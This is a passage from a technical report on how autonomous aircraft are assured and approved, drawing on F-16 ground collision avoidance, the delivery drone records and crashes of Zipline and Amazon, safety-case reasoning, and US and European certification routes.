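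height = *v* sin θ × *t* + *v*²(1 − cos θ) ÷ (4*g*) + margin

where *v* is the speed, θ the angle of the dive, *t* the time it takes to roll upright, and *g* the acceleration of gravity. The 4 assumes that the jet pulls five times the force of gravity and uses one of the five to support its own weight. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with one second to roll and a margin of 50 metres for errors in the map and the position, the jet needs about 290 metres. At 400 metres, a second earlier, the system would still leave the pilot alone.

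Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. If the system stepped in where a cautious pilot would pull up, it would keep interrupting them, and they would stop trusting it. It therefore acts only after a pilot in control would normally have done so, which also limits unwanted activations. Pilots can override it (Defence Blog). On the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot does not respond (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*).

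The test campaign ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If every pull-up counts as an independent trial, the zero-failure rule supports a claim of at most one failure in about 560 pull-ups. But each flight included about 16 pull-ups in the same jet on the same day, so they may not be independent. Counting each flight as one trial supports a claim of at most one failure in about 35 flights.

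Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in May 2016 an allied pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, and the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled it upright and saved it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

These saves are strong evidence that the function is worth having, because most of those pilots would otherwise have died. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because a count of saves leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent. Some problems emerged in service, and the squadron that tested the system continued testing fixes for them.

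AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. If it also prevented 98% of the aircraft losses from these crashes, it would prevent about a quarter of all F-16 losses. Collisions between aircraft need a separate system. The design implies that Auto GCAS also can't avoid a mast missing from the database, may act too late if GPS gives the wrong position, and can't save a jet that enters the dive described above at 200 metres, because too little height is left to recover.

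### Zipline's 130 million miles

Zipline, an American company that delivers medical supplies, food and shopping by drone, has flown more than 130 million commercial miles without a serious injury, according to its *Safety Facts*. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports a claim of fewer than one serious injury per 43 million miles.

Safety targets use hours instead of miles. If the drones average 60 miles per hour, they have flown about 2.2 million hours, which supports a rate below 1.4 deaths or serious injuries per million hours. SORA's target is one death per million hours. Even what Zipline calls the world's largest autonomous delivery system would need about 50 million more miles to demonstrate that target with 95% confidence.

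Zipline counts its own flights and injuries, and its fact sheet names no outside auditor. The FAA oversees its operations, but that doesn't necessarily include checking its totals. Zipline also wrote the slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that list 2.3 million flights with "0 injuries/fatalities". The wording of the claim varies between documents. The fact sheet refers to "serious injury", while a company announcement gives 135 million miles "without a safety incident". The last claim is much broader, because a drone that hits a parked car has had a safety incident even if nobody is injured.

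Zipline compares its record with driving, which over the same distance would produce more than 600 crashes, nearly 100 injuries and at least one death. The comparison favors the drones because most people hurt in car crashes are inside the cars, and drones carry nobody. The fact sheet also gives the crash count for cars but not for drones. A drone that can't resolve a fault comes down under a parachute, and the number of such landings would be the most useful figure for a regulator. The absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that averaged one death per 130 million miles would still have a 37% chance of none over that distance.

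### Amazon's missing denominator

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs up to 82 pounds, takes off vertically, cruises on wings and drops packages from about 13 feet. Amazon says that these drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. At least two crashed in that time. One hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas (Ryan, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*), and another came down on a garage in Michigan in November.

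The press statement's "hundreds of thousands" of flights could mean 200,000 or 900,000. If the average flight lasts 12 minutes, two crashes give a rate of 5 per 100,000 hours in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. The suburban limit for the smaller cargo drone in the earlier examples was 2 per 100,000 hours, so the statement is too vague to show whether the MK30's crash rate is below that limit. Even the lower rate would not demonstrate that the MK30 meets it, because with two crashes in 180,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as 3.5 per 100,000 at 95% confidence.

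At 6,000 flights a day, Amazon would collect the suburban test's 150,000 flight hours in about four months, compared with five years for a fleet of ten drones, so flying enough hours is no longer the obstacle. Outsiders could use the result only if the company published its hours, its crashes and the software version it flew.

### Motors that stopped in flight

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Oregon. It was returning to land when, at a height of 217 feet, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, explains that false lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed.

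The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gave the cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as quoted in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that the update made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The role of rain is therefore uncertain, though the role of the update is not disputed.

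Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in on contact with the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 registered a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. It called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. In March 2025, the FAA approved changes to the drone, including its altitude sensing. Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

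A conventional safety assessment should have caught this before either drone took off. Motors stopping in flight is an obvious failure condition, and assessors would ask whether one false reading could cause it. Programmers could then add a simple check. A drone descending at 3 metres per second takes 22 seconds to come down from 217 feet, so a reading of zero a moment after a reading of 217 must be wrong. None of this requires new methods for machine learning. Flight testing is an expensive way to find such an error, but it did expose this one over an empty range instead of a housing estate.

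### A crane on the route

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on customer flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the agency's records, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
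| 09:49 | The first drone, cruising at about 200 feet, hits the boom |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the boom |

The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. According to NTSB Reports, it dropped 145 feet in its last four seconds and ended up on the far side of the crane, which looks more like a fall after the impact than an attempt to avoid the crane.

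The NTSB's factual record gives no probable cause and doesn't establish whether either drone detected the crane's boom. Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, reports that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries and resumed them a day later. According to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, Amazon's own review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The finding of no fault could well be correct, because software that met its requirements would still have flown into the crane if those requirements assumed a clear route at 200 feet.

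The weak point was therefore in the specification. Amazon scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. If the scans were five hours apart, a crane raised at a random time between them would go unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. An engineer reviewing the concept of operations should have asked what protects the drone during that time. More frequent scans would shorten the gap, but only a forward-looking sensor that can detect a thin lattice boom would close it. Amazon would need statistical tests on real cranes to show that the sensor works. A simpler rule would be to stop launching along a route after losing a drone there, which would probably have saved the second aircraft.

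The accident's injury count also differs between sources. Local press reported that one person was treated for smoke inhalation after a battery caught fire, while the NTSB record lists no injuries.

### A cart and two cables

The MK30 has a function much like the cargo drone's landing-site judgement. In a *safe contingent landing*, it switches from forward to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested this function in Oregon by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone over the MK30 as it hovered. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the drone above and descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

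The NTSB attributed the crash to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. The operator reported no mechanical fault. The report does not explain the second take-off or list any design change. A team that tested each function alone could have missed this accident, because the drone avoided the hazard above it by moving into the one below. Simulations that combine hazards would be a cheap way to find such cases, and this staged flight shows that physical tests can find them too. (The report classifies the accident under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the drone was making the decisions, so a search of accident records for autonomy failures could easily miss it.)

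Delivery drones can also hit thin obstacles in customers' gardens, such as cables. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery. It damaged its propellers but made a safe contingent landing. FLYING reports that the FAA opened an inquiry and that the NTSB declined to investigate because the event was too minor.

A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery to a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller, went out of control and landed on the neighbour's garage. Nobody was hurt. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating, so there is no official cause yet.

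If Amazon changed its wire detection after Waco, the change was not enough to prevent what happened in the Michigan garden. The relevant evidence is a measured rate of missed cables over a random sample of real gardens, in different light and against different backgrounds. The Waco event was the kind of warning that service records are supposed to provide, but its mild outcome may have made it look less important than it was. The same mistake can damage a propeller or cause a crash, depending on how the drone hits the cable.

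### A boundary in the wrong place

The most serious injury in these cases involved the simplest function. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy at a 2024 holiday drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, and he needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the NTSB's final report. The show began with its flight area 59 feet out of position, closer to the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the drones' virtual boundary before take-off. The drone climbed to 138 feet, hovered and descended, reaching 66 miles per hour before it crossed the boundary and hit the boy at about 45 miles per hour. The pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show, believing that stepping in could create more hazards.

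At 45 miles per hour, a drone covers 59 feet in 0.9 seconds, so misplacing the show by that distance could use up most of the time a boundary function has to react. DO-178C records could not have revealed that night's wrong coordinates. Sky Elements, which ran the show, agreed with the findings and now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The independent verification addresses the cause most directly, and a regulator could have asked for evidence of it in advance. The evidence for the cargo drone's boundary function therefore has to include how the operator loads and checks the coordinates before each flight.

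### From one place to another

Auto GCAS keeps working in new places because terrain rarely changes and the same database covers all of them. Its record is evidence for functions that avoid mapped hazards and have a backup the aircraft can always perform. These include most of the cargo drone's boundary function and the part of its path planner that avoids surveyed obstacles. The record is not evidence for detecting cranes and cables, since a jet or drone that relied on a terrain database could have hit the Tolleson crane just as the MK30s did.

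The delivery fleets have shown that drones can fly established routes many times a day with few reported injuries. They provide much less evidence about flight close to the ground, and part of the difference between the companies may come from how they deliver. Zipline designs its operations to keep the aircraft far from people and obstacles, while Amazon's MK30 descends to about 13 feet, below many of the cables around a house. Zipline's millions of miles therefore don't show that an MK30 can deliver safely to a garden, even though both companies deliver shopping in American suburbs.

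Even for the same aircraft, an operating record from one environment may not carry over to another. After Amazon began flying its MK30 drone in the Arizona desert, it found that dust could interfere with the drone's altitude readings. It stopped commercial flights in January 2025 and resumed them that April, after the FAA approved the changes. Flights in cleaner air, however many, could not have shown how the sensor behaves in dust.

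Zipline's record also provides less evidence about deliveries to American homes than its total suggests. The company has made more than 2.5 million deliveries, a million of them in the year to July 2026, and about 70% of its flights now take place in the United States, according to Zipline (2026). If that share held all year, about 700,000 of that year's deliveries were American. With no serious injuries, 2.5 million deliveries support a serious injury rate below one in 830,000 deliveries, but 700,000 support only a rate below about one in 230,000. Deliveries in Rwanda are still good evidence about motors and batteries that the American aircraft share, provided that heat and workload are similar, but they don't count as evidence for a function that has to recognise a cable over a garden in Ohio.

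## Combining the evidence into a safety case and an approval

The safety case is the document that records which evidence supports which claim, so that a regulator can challenge the reasoning.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "a drone that crosses the outer line comes down inside the buffer". The *evidence* consists of test results, proofs and records. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the *assumptions* are the parts of that reasoning accepted without evidence.

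The cargo drone's boundary function shows why the argument needs writing out. Suppose 200 metres of empty ground lie between the outer line and the festival ground. The software records show that the motors stop within two seconds, in which the drone covers 70 metres at its top speed of 35 metres per second. From a height *h*, it then falls for

*t* = √(2*h* ÷ *g*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. From 60 metres, the fall takes 3.5 seconds and carries the drone another 122 metres, ignoring wind and air resistance. It lands 192 metres beyond the line, with 8 metres to spare.

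The software records support only the two-second figure in this calculation. The other figures come from speed tests, the height limit and the survey of the line. At the Orlando drone show, the flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of position. The same error here would be more than twice the spare distance, and the software records would all still be correct.

A compact safety case for the farmland route might look like this:

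| Function | Claim | Main evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside the boundary | After crossing the outer line, the drone comes down within 200 metres | Level A software records, tests of the power switch, flights with deliberate navigation failures | The crew has loaded the right coordinates |
| Planning a path | The drone stops before it reaches any obstacle | Proof that paths keep clear of mapped obstacles, braking tests with the heaviest load, measured distances at which the lidar detects wires | The lidar detects every unmapped wire or crane in time |
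| Judging a landing site | The drone lands on an obstruction in no more than one emergency in 2,000 | Records for the software that diverts to surveyed spots, 119 blocked spots without a miss, a log showing that one spot in 50 is blocked | The obstructions in the test resemble the ones that turn up in use |

The landing claim is much stricter than the farmland limit of one failure in 20 because a landing drone heads straight for anyone standing on the landing spot. The farmland limit assumed crashes at random places, where there is hardly ever a person.

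The table also shows where more evidence would help most. A second person checking the coordinates before each flight would greatly strengthen the boundary claim, while many more software records would add little.

A safety case that depends on several claims is less certain than any one of them. If it depends on three claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be only about 86% sure that all three are true. To be 95% sure of all three, the reviewer would need to be just over 98% sure of each.

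### When the evidence conflicts

A function can meet every written requirement and still fail in flight, as one did on the UH-1 helicopter when the safety pilot had to move the aircraft. The process records and the flight result can both be right, so the team should find the assumption that failed rather than weigh one against the other. The landing claim is unsupported until the team fixes that assumption.

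Pooling simulation and flight results can hide a conflict between them. Suppose a landing-site function fails in 5 of 10,000 simulated approaches and in 3 of 200 real ones. Together that is 8 failures in 10,200, or one in 1,275, which appears to meet a limit of one in 1,000. But if the simulator's rate of one in 2,000 were right, three or more failures in 200 flights would happen only about once in 6,500 such tests. The simulator is almost certainly wrong about the conditions in those flights, and the team has to set aside the simulated rate for those conditions until it can explain the difference.

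A safety case can also count the same protection twice. In the earlier example, a monitor and backup reduced the planner's crash rate to 1.1 per 100,000 hours. An engineer who took that figure from a test report, without noticing that the monitor had been on during the test, might apply the monitor's effect again. The safety case would then show about 1.2 crashes per 10 million hours, when the actual rate is around 90 times higher.

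The same mistake can happen with assurance levels. Fenn and colleagues' rule is that a design may take the credit only once, but designers can use the monitor-and-backup arrangement at several levels, from the whole aircraft down to a single component. For example, the planner's supplier may develop the planner to Level C because it contains a monitor, unaware that the drone's maker has already used a separate collision-avoidance system to justify the same reduction. Each company's documents would look correct on their own. A single list of every protection and the claims that rely on it would expose the overlap.

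The credit a safety case gives a monitor or backup also has to match the kind of failure it protects against. In the simplest designs that Fenn and colleagues discuss, a monitor protects against a function that gives wrong outputs, but gives less protection against one that stops working. A backup protects against a function that stops working, but only if the function can detect its own failure, and they have seen little evidence that learned perception systems can. If a monitor shuts down a drone's planner whenever the planned path looks wrong, collisions become less likely, but the drone is left without a planner more often. A safety case that takes credit for the reduced collision risk also has to count the more frequent loss of the planner.

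### NASA's assurance efficacy

Two protections may appear equally effective even when one is far harder to verify. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill propose comparing protections by their *assurance efficacy*, the amount by which each reduces the risk from a particular hazard during operation, compared with the same system without it. The result applies only to a stated arrangement of monitors and switching logic, because the same emergency landing can have different results with a cautious monitor than with a slow one.

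The team testing NASA's in-flight monitoring system for small drones identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. Only 472 were relevant failure cases, and removing duplicates left the 92 that the team ran on the bench. The reduction made testing feasible, but the safety argument depends on how the team decided which cases were relevant. A mistake at that step would not show in the results, since all 92 cases would still pass.

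In the same system, the risk program and the selection program each recommend a response, and if they disagree, the system uses the selection program's choice. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the selection program uses data from the risk program, so a wrong battery estimate could lead both to recommend the wrong response.

Neogi and colleagues warn against ranking protections by the total risk they remove. Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of killing someone and a 50% chance of losing its cargo. One protection cuts the chance of a death to 1% but does nothing for the cargo. Another cuts the chance of a death only to 8% but cuts the chance of losing the cargo to 5%. The second removes more total risk, 47 percentage points against 9, although the first prevents far more deaths.

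Some protections can't be ranked against each other. For example, a parachute makes a crash less severe, while a second battery makes a crash less likely. Even if both remove the same amount of risk, Neogi and colleagues would call them incomparable, because giving them the same score could lead to wrong conclusions about safety.

They are also wary of quantifying the idea, because risk estimates are hard to validate for a system that is still a concept, and rare events or unforeseen interactions may make the usual methods unreliable. They suggest looking at complexity, uncertainty and tolerance of change instead. One simple protection may be better than several that need complicated logic to choose among them. They have not yet defined or validated measures for any of this, so an applicant can't cite an efficacy score as evidence. The idea is more useful early in a design, when a team can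 still choose a protection it will be able to verify.

### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their conclusion, and that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service history was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

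The cargo drone's makers could easily do the same. If they ask whether the path planner met its requirements, a collision with an unmapped crane may not count against them. Amazon's own review found no fault in its systems after two of its drones hit a crane in Arizona. An unmapped crane would be one of the first answers if the makers asked how the drone could hit something.

One reply to Leveson keeps the safety case but makes the search for flaws part of it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask developers to record *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument may be wrong. They must then answer each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For the path planner, an entry might read, "The monitor uses the same lidar as the planner, so they may both miss the same wire." The entry stays open until the team has tested the lidar on real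 wires or added another sensor.

Recording doubts works only if somebody looks hard for them. The closed entries can give a reviewer some idea of whether anyone did. If the team answered forty doubts without changing the design, a test or an operating limit, it was probably writing down doubts it already knew how to answer.

Another reply is independent review, which helps because an outsider has less reason to want the case to succeed. But the Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to read the reports. A reviewer therefore needs time, technical knowledge and access to the raw results, and should be able to choose some of the tests. For the cargo drone, a reviewer who picks twenty landing spots without telling the developers would learn more than one who reads the report on the developers' 119 spots.

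These replies reduce the bias but don't remove it. They seem most valuable for the landing-site function, where the evidence depends on which images and sites the developers chose and what they counted as a failure. Evidence for the boundary function is harder to interpret wishfully, because anyone can measure where the drone came down.

### Four routes to approval

The same drone and the same evidence can go to different people depending on the route:

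| Route | Evidence the applicant provides | Who checks it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certification | Compliance with requirements that the authority sets for the design, including tests | The aviation authority | In use |
| Proposed US Part 108 | The manufacturer's tests and declaration against industry standards | Mainly the manufacturer, with acceptance by the FAA | Not yet a final rule |
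| US Section 927 waiver | A safety case for one operation, with supporting documents | The FAA, which also does its own risk analysis | The FAA has explained how it will use the power |
| European specific category | A risk assessment of the operation, with more evidence at higher risk | The national authority, and EASA for riskier designs | In use |

#### Type certification

For a type certificate, the authority starts from existing rules and can add special conditions, as EASA did for neural networks. If no existing rules suit the aircraft, the FAA can treat it as a *special class* and write criteria for it. The FAA did this for Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone, and the criteria took effect on 12 February 2024.

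This route gives the authority the most control over the evidence. It suits unusual designs because someone decides what each one must demonstrate, but that also makes it slow. A cargo drone with a type certificate would still need a separate test of its landing-site function in the safety case, because durability and reliability flights can miss a function that the drone hardly ever uses.

#### Part 108

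The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes Part 108, a set of rules for routine low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight. These rules would replace much case-by-case approval with common standards.

Under the proposal described in the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including everything they carry, and would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry consensus standards and set operating limitations. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that, under what the proposal calls *airworthiness acceptance*, manufacturers would use FAA-approved standards to show that they meet the FAA's requirements for design, testing and production. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry trade association AUVSI,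 compares this self-declared compliance with the system for light-sport aircraft.

Operators would need separate approval, either a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for the rest. An accepted drone therefore could not fly wherever its maker chose.

US law already has a narrower version of the manufacturer's declaration. Under the eCFR's *Declaration of compliance*, an applicant can submit a declaration for FAA acceptance that a small drone meets the requirements for two categories of flight over people. Those requirements mainly limit the injury the drone could cause if it hit someone, which a laboratory can measure in a few impact tests. It is much harder to test whether a drone can recognise an obstructed landing spot, so the older declaration offers little reassurance about the new one.

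When manufacturers declare compliance, the people who write the standards make most of the judgements. A declaration could be very informative if the standard states how many blocked landing spots a drone must recognise, who chooses them and what counts as a miss. If the standard only requires the manufacturer to "demonstrate safe landing", two companies could submit the same declaration with very different evidence. The main standard for learned components, ARP6983, was still a draft in late October 2026, and its scope excludes anything above Level C. Part 108 would therefore probably help the boundary function before it helped a learned landing-site function.

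The weight limit also matters. A 1,320-pound (600-kilogram) drone is 24 times as heavy as the cargo drone's limit of 25 kilograms, so it has 24 times the kinetic energy at the same speed. The large drone may therefore need more checking to fly over houses than the small one needs to fly over fields.

More than half of the original comments on the FAA's Part 108 proposal addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft would have to yield to Part 108 drones unless the crewed aircraft broadcast their position. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, lists other exceptions for aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, busy controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on right of way and related questions until 11 February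 2026.

A rule that requires pilots to give way to drones isn't evidence that they can see the drones in time to do so. From a kilometre away, a drone three metres across looks about a third as wide as the full moon. If a light aircraft and the drone are closing at 90 metres per second, the pilot has 11 seconds from that distance to find it, recognise it and turn. In the earlier encounter example, aircraft without transponders accounted for most of the remaining collision risk. Changing who must give way would not lower that risk unless pilots saw the drones. A safety case that relied on the new right of way would therefore need to list the pilot's ability to see the drone in time among its assumptions.

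The rule is late. The FAA missed a September 2024 deadline for the proposal and published it in August 2025. An executive order then required a final rule within 240 days, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) put at 2 April 2026. According to AVweb, the final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026 at the White House's regulatory office, which had held it since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December. AVweb also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Until the final rule is published, manufacturers can prepare their evidence but can't know exactly what they will have to declare.

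#### Section 927 waivers

Section 927 of a 2024 law lets the FAA waive any of its regulations for a drone operation. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* describes the FAA's notice of 1 April 2026 on how it would do this. Unlike an applicant for an exemption, an applicant for a waiver doesn't have to show that the operation benefits the public. Both applicants must show that the operation would not adversely affect safety, or would be as safe as under the rule.

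The FAA considers four grounds for using a waiver, and one may be enough:

- The operation has little effect on the public, such as a test in a closed area.
- It is infrequent and valuable, such as disaster relief.
- It involves a new technology or a kind of operation without precedent.
- The waiver process itself would lead to a safer result, for example by giving an operator time to prepare.

The waiver application has to name each regulation to be waived and include a well-documented safety case. Supporting documents include the concept of operations, the emergency procedures, the training programme, the flight history and a risk analysis. The applicant can't pursue an exemption at the same time, but the FAA says early on whether a waiver is the right route.

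The third ground is hard for a new function to meet because it has little flight history to submit. To build that history, the cargo drone's makers could apply under the first ground to fly over a closed test area, collect results from real landing spots, and use them in a later application for deliveries. A waiver doesn't come with a standard that lists the tests, so the quality of the check depends heavily on the FAA's own analysts. That flexibility is useful for trials, but it makes waivers a poor permanent basis for a large delivery network because each case would rest on a separate judgement.

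#### The European specific category

In Europe, an operator in the *specific category* applies to a national aviation authority for permission to run an operation it has described. Most operators use SORA to assess the risk. If the chance of meeting other aircraft is low, our farmland flight is rated SAIL III, where the designer's own statement may be enough. Without mitigations, the suburban flight is rated SAIL V, and the drone needs a type certificate.

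The difference in scrutiny is large, and the parachute and shelter credits in the earlier example would bring the suburban flight back down to SAIL III. The operator could then fly over houses with a landing-site function that no authority had examined in detail. The parachute and the roofs may well protect people, but the operator has already taken credit for the parachute and must not count it again in the safety case to argue that a landing-site error is less severe.

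An experienced operator can also obtain a certificate that lets it approve some operations itself, as in Matternet's plans for Switzerland. This saves the authority and the operator time, but the people who check a new route then work for the company that wants to fly it, so confirmation bias becomes a practical concern again.

Depending on what a particular standard or official requires, an applicant may gain approval for the learned landing-site function by any of these routes without a measured rate of missed obstructions. The safety case should include that rate even if it is not required.

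### Monitoring after approval

The operator can check each assumption in the safety case by measuring it in service. The landing claim depends on one surveyed spot in 50 being blocked, so 500 visits should include about 10 blocked spots. If the operator logs 25, the true figure is nearer one in 20. With a network that misses one obstruction in 40, the drone would then land on an obstruction once in 800 emergencies, instead of the claimed once in 2,000. This could happen without any change to the drone, for example if farmers started parking trailers on the flat ground.

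Accidents would reveal this far too late, because emergency landings are rare and most spots are clear. The operator can find out within weeks by recording how often spots are blocked, how often the monitor intervenes and how far away the lidar detects wires. The operator also has to decide in advance which result stops the flights, because after a profitable month it may dismiss 25 blocked spots as unusual instead of recognizing that an assumption has failed.

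Small changes can add up in the same way. The boundary function has 8 metres to spare. Suppose the operator raises the height limit from 60 to 65 metres, which carries a falling drone another 5 metres. Later, the maker relaxes the motor cut-off from 2 to 2.1 seconds so that it can use a cheaper switch, which adds 3.5 metres. Either change alone would fit within the spare distance, but together they add 8.5 metres and put the drone inside the festival ground.

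Fenn and colleagues use the aviation term *practical drift* for this gradual move away from the approved baseline while everyone still presumes that the operation is safe. They raise it as an objection to designs, borrowed from self-driving cars, that accept smaller safety margins when the situation seems less risky. Aviation's fail-safe principles keep a margin for unforeseen conditions, so an applicant would have to show that the system is also safe at every smaller margin. The same reasoning applies to an operator who wants to reduce a buffer after a thousand uneventful flights. Because the drone rarely needed the buffer on those flights, they don't show that a smaller one would be enough.

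Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines*, reports that from 11 January 2027 a rule will let drone owners use an inspection programme from the manufacturer or one of their own. In the version that the FAA (2024) proposed, the agency would have to approve an owner's programme. Mechanical inspections under these programmes can find a cracked arm or a worn bearing, but a mechanic can't find a wrong weight in a neural network by looking at the drone.

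### What must be shown again after a change

Amazon's two MK30s fell from the sky because of a software update, so approval of one version can't automatically cover the next. Developers first do a *change impact analysis*, in which they trace what the change could affect and decide which evidence still applies. For the cargo drone, the result might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What the team must show again |
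|---|---|---|
| New boundary coordinates | Software records and tests of the power switch | The survey, the width of the buffer and the loaded coordinates |
| Updated path planner | Records for an unchanged monitor and backup | How often the planner needs the monitor, and whether the new version fits its timing |
| Retrained landing network | Records for the software that diverts the drone | Data and training records, detection rates, and agreement between the trained and deployed versions |
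| Different lidar | Proofs about paths around mapped obstacles | Detection distances, stopping distances and the lidar model in the simulator |
| New suburban route | Motor and battery records from similar conditions | Severity, crash limits, landing spots and every claim that depends on people or obstacles below |

The case in the first row is easy to handle badly because nobody has changed the software. The retrained network takes the most work. A network that has learned to recognise trailers may have become worse at recognising people, so the team has to test both.

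Repeated testing makes it more likely that a network will pass by luck. A network exactly at the limit of one miss in 40 has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 119 blocked spots with no misses. If the company trains ten such versions and tests each, the chance that at least one passes, and can be released, rises to about 40% if their results are independent. The safety case should therefore include every version the team tested, including the failures, and the team should keep a set of spots that it uses only for the final check. Once the developers have studied the network's mistakes on those spots, they need new ones to test the next version.

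The route to approval also determines who must agree to the change. The holder of a type certificate classifies a design change as minor or major, and the authority examines major changes more closely. In Europe's specific category, the operator must apply for an updated authorisation if the operation or its safety measures change significantly. A waiver covers the operation described in the application, so a retrained network might fall outside it if the safety case named the old version.

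A company that updates its software every month will want to avoid repeating the whole process each time. It can agree in advance with the authority on a plan that states which parts may change, which tests every version must pass, and which results would stop a release. Such a plan could work well for the path planner, because the monitor and backup stay the same and the team can measure how often they intervene. It would be less useful for the landing network, because each retrained version needs a fresh sample of blocked spots, which takes thousands of ordinary visits to collect.
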